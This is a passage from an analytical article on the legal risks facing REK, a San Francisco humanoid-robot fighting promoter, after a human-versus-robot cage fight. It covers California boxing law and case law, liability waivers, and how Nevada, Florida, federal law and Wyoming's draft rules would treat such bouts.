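Other states have prosecuted organisers. In April 2019 the Maricopa County attorney in Arizona charged Roland Sarria and Todd Whitmoyer over two unsanctioned events held in September 2018, according to the Arizona Department of Gaming's *Self-Proclaimed “Godfather” of Arizona Mixed Martial Arts Charged on Numerous Criminal Offenses* (2019). Each man faced four misdemeanor charges for failing to get a licence and failing to provide a doctor. KTAR reported that each charge carried up to four months in jail.

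In New York, the promoter David Archambault pleaded guilty to misdemeanors over unlicensed fights in Lake George and Saratoga Springs, according to Pollstar's *Boxing Promoter Pleads Guilty*. At one of the fights, a 34-year-old man knocked out a teenager. The state's athletic commission had referred the case to the attorney general, and California's commission could do the same with REK.

Both cases are worse for the promoter than REK's. The fights were between people, so nobody could dispute the meaning of "persons", and the New York case involved a badly mismatched teenager. LaPenna, by contrast, is an adult who praised Liv afterwards and would be a reluctant prosecution witness.

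No report up to late November 2026 mentions a charge, fine or lawsuit over the September fight. This is only weak evidence that REK is safe, because the Arizona charges came seven months after the events. A similar delay would put charges against REK in April 2027, well within the time limit. Still, with no serious injury and no repeat of the fight, a busy prosecutor has little reason to take the case.

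### Hudson v. Craft

A fighter's injury claim could cost REK far more than any of these fines. The main California precedent is *Hudson v. Craft*, which the California Supreme Court decided on 22 March 1949.

Guy Hudson was 18 when he fought at a carnival run by Orville Craft and others. The carnival charged separate admission to its boxing shows and gave prize money to the fighters, but it had no licence from the commission and didn't follow the commission's rules. According to Hudson's complaint, the organisers asked him to fight and promised him $5, about $70 in today's money. His opponent, Henry Moe, hit him in the face and body and injured him. Hudson sued, and his father joined the case to recover the medical bills. They named Moe as a defendant too, but never served him with the papers.

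The organisers responded with a demurrer, an objection that a complaint, even if everything in it is true, gives no legal ground for a claim. The trial judge agreed but let Hudson rewrite the complaint. Hudson didn't, so the judge dismissed the case, and Hudson appealed.

Hudson had agreed to be hit, and American courts disagreed about whether consent blocked a claim for injury in an illegal fight. Most let the fighters sue each other, because nobody could validly consent to a breach of the peace. Critics replied that this rewarded people for taking part. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, agreed with the critics that consent normally blocks a claim even when the fight is a crime. But it made an exception for laws meant to protect a particular group of people from risks they may not appreciate. A member of that group can't give up the protection by consenting.

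Justice Jesse Carter, writing for the majority, put California's boxing laws within the exception because they were meant to protect fighters. He saw the promoter as the "chief offender" because the promoter makes the fight happen. A promoter who holds an unlicensed match in violation of those laws is therefore liable to an injured fighter, and the fighter's consent is no defence. The organisers also could not argue that Hudson was as guilty as they were, since the law was there to protect him.

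The court reversed the dismissal, so Hudson could go back to the trial court and try to prove that the unlicensed match had caused his injuries. It didn't award him any money or decide whether he could have won a claim against Moe.

Justice Douglas Edmonds agreed with the result but thought the majority had created a "quite indefinite pattern of liability". He would have treated Hudson as an employee whom the carnival had put to work in unsafe conditions. That approach would help LaPenna only if REK had hired him.

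### How much of Hudson applies to LaPenna

Hudson was legally a minor, because adulthood then began at 21, while LaPenna is 29. This difference has limited importance, because the boxing law of the time let people fight in licensed matches at 18, and Hudson was old enough. Carter also wrote that the need for protection was "especially true" of a lad of 18, which implies that older fighters need some protection too.

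LaPenna's eagerness is a better point for REK. The carnival recruited Hudson, whereas LaPenna, according to Attack of the Fanboy, contacted REK first. Carter's reasoning treats the promoter as the person who brings the fight about, and LaPenna did some of that himself. But REK supplied the robots, pilot, cage and audience, and could have refused him. The law also protects fighters from their own bad decisions, so it doesn't clearly exclude a man who was eager for a dangerous fight.

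REK could also point out that the court declined to state a general rule and said each situation needs "individual consideration". A missing licence alone might not have been enough for Carter, who compared it with driving without a licence. He relied on the law's requirement that officials supervise a match in person, and on the fact that the carnival had also ignored the commission's rules. LaPenna would therefore have a stronger case if he could show that REK had no doctor or independent referee.

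He would also have to show that the breach caused his injury. This is fairly easy to argue for his hand, because he would probably have worn padded gloves in a licensed fight. REK could answer that a padded glove may not protect a hand that hits a steel frame. If a kick had broken his ribs instead, he would have to show that an earlier stoppage, better protection or a refused licence would have prevented the injury.

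*Hudson* helps LaPenna only if the Boxing Act or section 412 covers his fight. If Liv is right about "two persons", the laws that Carter relied on don't apply, and neither does the rule that consent is no defence. The phrase should mean the same in a criminal trial as in a claim for damages, so a court that accepted Liv's reading would also remove LaPenna's best argument.

No later decision appears to have overruled *Hudson*. The second *Restatement of Torts*, published in 1979, kept the exception for laws that protect a particular group. But California has since changed how it treats assumption of risk, the principle that people who choose a dangerous activity accept some of its dangers. Courts don't seem to have decided how *Hudson* applies to an unlicensed MMA promoter under the newer rules.

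### What the waiver can cover

LaPenna's waiver released REK from liability even if he died, according to Attack of the Fanboy. California courts usually enforce waivers for risky recreation. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), for example, an appeal court held that a student's waiver blocked his parents' claim after he died on a scuba course. If the Boxing Act doesn't apply and LaPenna's waiver was clearly written, it would probably protect REK against a claim of ordinary carelessness.

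A waiver wouldn't protect REK from every claim. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a waiver. The California Supreme Court held that such a waiver can't excuse future gross negligence, which means a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do.

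On the known facts, gross negligence would be hard to prove against REK, because it made LaPenna wear motorcycle gear and a helmet and ended the third bout when he asked. Proof would be easier if REK had no way to switch off a robot, or if a known fault made one keep kicking an unconscious man. REK already knew from the DeREK accident that a robot could thrash when its feet left the ground. If the same thing happened in a cage and REK had done nothing to prevent it, a jury might well call that an extreme departure from ordinary care.

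Section 1668 of the Civil Code also bars contracts that excuse someone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or a "violation of law". In *Capri v. L.A. Fitness International* (2006), a man slipped beside a gym's swimming pool and said the gym had broken state safety law. The appeal court wouldn't let the gym use his waiver against that part of the claim. If REK broke the Boxing Act, LaPenna could make the same argument, as well as relying on *Hudson*.

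Assumption of risk could protect REK even without a waiver. The leading case, *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), arose from a touch football game in which one player injured another's finger so badly that it was later amputated. The California Supreme Court held that people playing a sport don't have to protect each other from its inherent risks. A player is liable only for injuring someone intentionally or for conduct so reckless that it falls outside the ordinary range of the sport.

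The rule for organisers is slightly stricter. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), a case about bumper cars, the same court explained that they must not unreasonably increase the risks beyond those that are part of the activity. Being kicked is plainly part of a cage fight, and LaPenna had seen what the robot could do before he asked for more padding. A software fault that makes a robot strike after the pilot has told it to stop is much less clearly part of the sport. A court would have to decide which risks are normal in a sport with almost no history.

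Breaking a safety law doesn't always defeat this defence. In *Cheong v. Antablin* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that a county's skiing ordinance didn't make one skier liable to another for an ordinary collision. The Boxing Act is a better basis for a claim because it puts duties on promoters specifically to keep fighters safe. I therefore think *Hudson* would still support a claim over an ordinary unlicensed boxing match, but the result is much less certain for a fight with a robot.

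A waiver also binds only the people who sign it and, in many cases, their families. If a robot's head had flown into the audience, an injured spectator could have sued REK for carelessness whatever LaPenna had signed, unless the ticket included its own waiver.

### Whether Liv is right not to worry

Liv told the Los Angeles Times that a court case would bring REK publicity even if it ended in a fine. His reasoning holds if only the fine is counted, because the highest criminal fine comes to about $4,000 with surcharges, less than half the starting price of a private REK event. Jail is unlikely for a first offence with no serious injury. In many misdemeanor cases a California judge can also offer diversion, which ends in dismissal if the defendant meets certain conditions.

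Besides the fine, a conviction could hurt his chances of getting a licence. Section 18868 lets the commission count a conviction against a licence applicant, and section 18840 lets it consider an applicant's character. This matters if REK ever seeks approval to put a person in the cage again.

Liv's confidence makes least sense when it comes to injuries. Treating a severe brain injury can cost millions of dollars over a lifetime, and a young company may not have that money. Its insurer might refuse to pay claims from an unlicensed fight, and California law bars insurance for harm an insured person causes wilfully. Millions of people watched LaPenna lose his breath and hurt his hand, but a video of a man being paralysed would be a different kind of publicity, and few sponsors would want their name on it.

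REK's own publicity could then help the injured fighter. His lawyer could cite the claimed 850-pound kick to show that REK knew the danger, and REK would have to defend the figure or admit that it was advertising. The lawyer could also cite Liv's remark that the robots were ready for "amateur fighters" to show that REK chose less experienced opponents.

LaPenna is unlikely to sue. His known injury is minor, he is on good terms with Liv, and a jury could reduce any award because he chose to punch a metal robot. He generally has until 18 September 2028 to file. A future opponent may be less friendly with Liv or more badly hurt, and so more likely to sue.

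State approval would reduce some of this risk. The MMA Draw's *how UFC got California to sanction Power Slap* says that a federal judge in Nevada, Jennifer Dorsey, gave promoters much stronger protection from lawsuits over fights that a state commission has approved. This probably overstates the ruling's effect, because a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. But a promoter with approval can at least show that officials checked the fighters and the safety arrangements, and would have medical insurance to cover treatment. After an unlicensed fight, REK might have to pay for treatment itself.

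## What the organisers can stage instead: robot-only fights and other states

REK can avoid most of these risks by keeping people out of the cage, as it did at nearly all its earlier shows.

Cix Liv came to robot fighting from virtual reality (VR), where he had co-founded LIV, a tool for livestreaming games, and YUR, a fitness tracker. According to UploadVR, he first planned REK in 2022 as a mixed-reality fighting game, but gave it up in 2023 because few people were interested and headsets were awkward to use outdoors. By May 2025 he had revived it as a VR game whose best players would pilot real robots. His original co-founders were Amanda Watson and Nima Zeighami, according to Skarredghost's *A short visit with a lot of fun at REK* (2026).

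Futurism reports that by August 2025 Liv had won a big fight in another San Francisco league, Ultimate Fighting Bots, and kept four humanoids in a warehouse. On 23 September REK held a preview at a boxing gym on Van Ness Avenue, where the MMA fighters Hyder Amil and Jessica-Rose Clark piloted the robots, according to *Futuristic Fight Club* (Stone, 2025). REK planned a larger show for that Friday, probably the one at the Temple Night Club where Amil lost on a decision to Justin Kan, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. In a post reproduced by SFist, Mike Kalil says the organisers reported selling nearly 3,400 tickets. The club holds about 2,500 people standing, and many ticket holders reportedly couldn't get in.

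In February 2026, spectators paid about $60 to $80 to watch a 13-year-old named Dash beat a former UFC fighter, each of them piloting a Unitree G1, according to eWeek's *Chinese Humanoid Robots Fight in San Francisco, Sparking New Boxing League Plans* (2026). The robots needed people to help them up after a fall. Four months later, Skarredghost watched one of REK's robots get up quickly from any position. Pilots steered it and most of the other robots in the building with gamepads, so Nick may well have used one against LaPenna too.

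That building was REK's new shop, a 6,000-square-foot space on Van Ness Avenue with a cage in the middle. REK planned to sell, rent and repair humanoids there and to teach people how to program and walk them, according to *Giant fighting robots step into the ring at new San Francisco storefront* (Stone, 2026). In October, the company said it had held 14 events in nine cities, including private shows at the offices of OpenAI and xAI.

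REK hasn't published its income, but tickets alone probably don't pay for a small show. At February's prices, 200 spectators would bring in $12,000 to $16,000, little more than the $10,000 starting price of a private event. eWeek prices a T800 at around $40,000, so one badly damaged robot could cost more than the show earns in ticket sales. That may be why REK also wants to sell and repair robots.

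The simulator is unlikely to earn much yet. In November, Chip.pl's *Roboty okładają się pięściami i ostrzami na ringu. Ludzie tylko trzymali kontroler* (2026) still described it as awaiting release on Steam. It is more useful for finding pilots such as Hiroyuki Osone, who qualified for the August gala from his home in Japan and won it.

Robot-only shows also have to compete with the fight that made REK famous. Digital Trends' *Remember that brutal human vs robot cage fight* calls LaPenna's appearance a publicity stunt, but suggests it may have shown REK the format audiences want. REK has since armed its robots to try to make the robot-only fights more dramatic.

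### The armed fights

REK announced a show called "REK Deathmatch" for 9 October in San Francisco, billed it as the first fight between humanoids with blades, and said it had sold out. It is unclear whether the show took place. None of the later coverage describes it or names a winner, and on 19 October Attack of the Fanboy wrote that REK had no fights scheduled. The next San Francisco event included blades, so REK may have postponed the show.

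That event, REK 2.1, took place on 20 November before about 200 people. Four robots fought three bouts. VietNamNet names them: T-Rek, with a silver skull and glowing red eyes; Radar-72, in a helmet and desert camouflage; Bad Boy, in a horned purple helmet; and Lectile, with decoration that imitated braided hair. T-Rek beat Radar-72 with a kick in about 90 seconds. Radar-72 couldn't get up, and technicians carried it out on a stretcher.

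For the final, REK fixed three metal blades to each of the robots' hands. The robots fenced, tried flying kicks and attacked each other on the floor. 商傳媒 calls the blades "blade-shaped" accessories, so they may not have been sharp. It also reports that the impacts and sparks made some spectators worry about safety, while another found the short, tense bouts more enjoyable than ordinary sport.

Other organisers work on a much larger scale. EngineAI's tournament in Shenzhen in July drew 32 international teams, according to Freedom Bunker, and eWeek puts the winner's prize in its league at $1.4 million. A broken robot is mostly a repair expense for REK, but EngineAI's engineers can learn from each failure what to strengthen before the company sells more T800s.

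China also held the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, where more than 500 robots from 16 countries competed in events including kickboxing, according to Cowboy State Daily. In Las Vegas, BattleBots runs what it calls the first daily robot-combat show, with tickets from $45. Its machines are mostly low, wheeled vehicles rather than humanoids, but they have drawn paying audiences for years with no person in the arena.

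### What protects the audience

The commission has not tried to regulate REK's robot-only shows, so no combat-sports official checks the cage, the blades or the emergency stop. General laws still apply. Fire rules limit how many people a venue can admit, an important protection on a night when REK sold about 900 more tickets than the club could hold. California's workplace rules require employers to keep technicians reasonably safe, and an injured spectator can sue for negligence.

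None of these laws sets a standard for a barrier around fighting humanoids. The barrier that robots crashed into in November would also need to stop smaller objects. A broken piece of blade flying upwards at 10 metres per second could rise about 5 metres, so walls without a roof might not be enough.

The shop may be riskier than the shows, because visitors there can stand next to the machines. When Skarredghost's writer tried to shake hands with one robot, it threw a punch at him. Another, a small one, ran into objects and walls while chasing a football. He enjoyed both encounters. But in June Liv told Stone that a blow from one of the new six-foot robots would be like being hit by a bat at 100 miles per hour. Even if Liv was exaggerating to sell tickets, REK should keep customers well out of reach of those robots.

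### Would Las Vegas be easier?

Liv has talked about taking human-robot fights to Las Vegas, but Nevada's law is worse for him than California's. It regulates "unarmed combat", which Public.Law's *NRS 467.0107* defines as "boxing or any form of competition in which a blow is usually struck", where the blow "may reasonably be expected to inflict injury".

LaPenna's fights easily fit that definition. REK told both sides to try their best, so each bout was a competition. The fights centred on punches and kicks, and a kick from a metal foot can be expected to injure someone. The definition doesn't require two persons, so Liv's main argument doesn't apply. In a separate section, Public.Law's *NRS 467.0108* defines an unarmed combatant as "any person who engages in unarmed combat", paid or unpaid. LaPenna would be one, even if the robot and its pilot were not.

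REK could argue that a competition needs at least two competitors and that a machine can't be one, but people ordinarily say that a chess player competes against a computer, and Nick was competing too in REK's case. REK could also argue that a fight against a weapon isn't "unarmed", but that argument would rest on the label alone, because the statutory definition doesn't exclude weapons. Making the robot autonomous would probably make no difference in Nevada, because the definition depends on whether blows are likely to injure, not on who decides to throw them.

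According to Public.Law's *NRS 467.070*, Nevada's commission has sole authority over every contest or exhibition of unarmed combat in the state, and nobody may hold one except under its rules. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 467* (2026), revised in April, still contains both definitions.

REK would therefore have to apply, and Nevada has a reputation for being strict. The boxer Chase De Moor called it "one of the hardest places to get sanctioned" and said its commission doesn't allow mismatches, according to EssentiallySports' *Adin Ross Warned About NSAC's Strict Rules as He Eyes Vegas Event*. De Moor was teasing a rival promoter, so he may have exaggerated, but a strict commission would question a fight between a beginner and a machine that doesn't tire. However, Nevada approved slap fighting before California did, so it is willing to consider unusual formats.

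*Human vs Robot Boxing Fight Ends in Surprise Domination* (McDougall, 2026) reports on a boxing match between a person and a robot at a large technology conference in Las Vegas in January, eight months before LaPenna's fight. This casts doubt on REK's claim to have held the first such fight. It is unclear whether Nevada's commission approved the bout or knew about it. Either way, a trade show demonstration is weak evidence that the commission would approve a ticketed cage fight.

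### Florida and federal law

Florida might suit Liv better, though more because of how officials apply its law than the law itself. Chapter 548 of the Florida Statutes defines a match as a contest or an exhibition. Larry Goldberg, who promotes boxing in New Jersey and New York, writes in *Real Fights and Fake Fights Cannot Share a Ring* that an exhibition covers people who trade blows to the head without necessarily trying to win, and that the law has no exemption for entertainment. He was writing about a Florida show at which a man in a mascot costume punched an overwhelmed opponent while a streamer acted as referee.

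Florida's definitions of a contest and an exhibition refer to the people taking part in the plural, so REK could try Liv's argument again there. It would be weaker than in California, where the definition explicitly requires "two or more", because Florida's general rules for reading statutes let a plural word cover a single person. A court could still decide that boxing needs two boxers and that a robot isn't one. The state would then have to argue that Nick was the second boxer.

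If REK loses that argument, it could face a heavier penalty in Florida than in California. Florida treats a fighter who receives more than $50 as a professional, and a professional match needs a licensed promoter, the commission's approval and a referee chosen by the commission. If the fighter is unpaid, an approved amateur organisation must supervise the match. Goldberg says that anyone who holds, promotes or sponsors a fight without that supervision commits a third-degree felony. The maximum prison term for that in Florida is five years, ten times the maximum under California's Boxing Act.

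Yet Florida's commission had issued a permit for the show with the mascot. The promoter later described the mascot segment as show content rather than a sanctioned bout. Goldberg argues that the law doesn't allow this distinction, and the wording he quotes seems to support him. He also complains that Florida and Georgia keep approving fights that New Jersey and New York would refuse. He has a business interest in praising the two states where he works, but his examples suggest that Florida's regulators might be more sympathetic to REK than Nevada's.

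Federal law is unlikely to stop REK in any state. The federal boxing statute, in GovInfo's copy, defines a professional boxing match as a boxing contest "between individuals for financial compensation". "Between" implies at least two individuals, and a robot is not one. Even if Nick counts as the second individual, LaPenna's bouts included kicks and takedowns, so they weren't boxing in the ordinary sense, and nobody has reported that he was paid. A human-robot match limited to punches, with a paid boxer and a paid pilot, would come closer to meeting the definition.

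Congress has been considering changes to that statute. In September 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee was due to work on the Muhammad Ali American Boxing Revival Act, which would set the first federal minimum medical standards of their kind for boxers. According to Goldberg's *Congress Marks Up the Ali Act Wednesday*, both the House and Senate versions would still leave state commissions to decide whether a fight should happen.

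The Association of Boxing Commissions, the national body for state regulators, publishes the federal statute but doesn't appear to have taken a position on fights with robots. Its president also runs Florida's commission, so he may have to decide on such a fight there before the association takes a position.

### Wyoming's draft rules

Wyoming is the only state known to have drafted rules for these fights. Bryan Pedersen, the chair of the state's commission, began drafting them after watching a video in which a person kicked a robot and it kicked back. Cowboy State Daily published the main points of his draft in November 2025, ten months before LaPenna entered the cage.

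The draft calls a fighting robot a "synthetic combatant". The term takes in any electromechanical, mechatronic or "software-driven" machine, provided that it is "designed to engage in regulated combat sports activity". The draft covers robots that fight each other as well as robots that fight people, so it would apply to all of REK's shows. It would require the following:

- **Operators:** the person controlling a robot needs a licence, on terms similar to those for trainers and referees.
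- **Shutoff:** every robot must have a failsafe device that referees and the commission's inspectors can use to switch it off.
- **Weapons:** robots may not use projectiles, fire, chemical agents or high-voltage electricity.
- **Hybrid bouts:** the commission must approve each fight between a person and a robot individually, with additional medical oversight.

The definition avoids the main problem in California. Because it includes anything "software-driven", a promoter couldn't escape the rules by replacing the pilot with a program. But a promoter could argue that a robot was not "designed" for combat, since EngineAI originally developed the T800 for industrial work and REK adapts robots that their makers sell for general use. Adding "or adapted" would fix this.

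The phrase "regulated combat sports activity" also doesn't specify which activities Wyoming regulates. The state's existing rules, as of September 2024, define a bout as a match, exhibition or contest "between two contestants", according to Justia's *Wyoming Administrative Code*. Unless the commission also changes that definition or lets a machine be a contestant, it could face the same argument Liv is having with California.

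The shutoff rule is the most useful of the four because it lets someone other than the pilot shut the robot off. It should also specify how the robot must behave when a referee stops it, since cutting the power could make it fall on the fighter.

The list of banned weapons, as Cowboy State Daily reports it, doesn't include blades, so REK's November final might have been legal under the draft. The newspaper also mentions no limit on how hard a robot may hit a person. Pedersen said a robot could stop a millimetre from someone's face or, with too much power, break an eye socket. The commission could set a force limit when it approved a particular hybrid bout, but a promoter wouldn't know the limit in advance.

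There is no sign that Wyoming has adopted the draft or approved a hybrid bout. The Wyoming Combat Sports Commission announced a public notice period ending on 22 January 2026, but it may have been for other rules. If the commission adopts the draft, it will also need to be sure that its governing law lets it regulate machines. The Wyoming Legislature (2020) renamed the state's mixed martial arts board, gave it duties over boxing and required it to make rules, several years before the state began planning for robots.

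### Old definitions or new rules

California's approach is fast. The commission needed only a letter to get people out of REK's cage, at least for now, and it didn't have to decide how strong a robot may be or what counts as a safe emergency stop. Nobody has good injury data for these fights, so it is reasonable to refuse them until a promoter provides some. Refusing also avoids giving a dangerous new format the prestige of state approval.

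But the letter depends on a disputed definition. If a court agreed with Liv, California would have no special rules for human-robot fights, and the next promoter could hold one without a doctor or a shutoff device. The letter also gives a careful promoter little guidance. REK knows that it should have asked for approval, but not what tests or equipment the commission would want.

Pedersen wants to write the rules before the fights begin rather than react afterward. "I want to make rules on my toes," he told Cowboy State Daily. He compared the problem to matching a new fighter with someone who has fought 40 times, which commissions already try to prevent. A promoter who has to install a shutoff device and license the pilot before selling tickets is less likely to discover a safety problem during a fight.

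Early rules can also be wrong or go out of date. REK moved from 80-pound robots to 200-pound ones in about a year, and a force or weight limit written for the smaller robots might have made little sense for the larger ones. Wyoming also likes to be the first state to host new kinds of fights, and if it attracts promoters that way, it may find it hard to refuse the next one. It hosted early bare-knuckle fights and "Ice Wars", a form of bare-knuckle boxing on ice, and Pedersen says a 2020 fight there under the rules of lethwei, a sport from Myanmar, drew 3.1 million streaming views.

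In practice the two approaches differ less than they seem to. Wilkins points out that California can already decide on human-robot fights case by case, and the Wyoming draft would let that state do the same for hybrid bouts. Wyoming's approach would be better for fighters, because an official could switch off the robot, and for promoters, because they would at least know some of the requirements. California could get most of these benefits if the legislature added machines to the Boxing Act's definition of an opponent and the commission published a short list of conditions, starting with the shutoff. The commission could still reject any fight that looked too dangerous.
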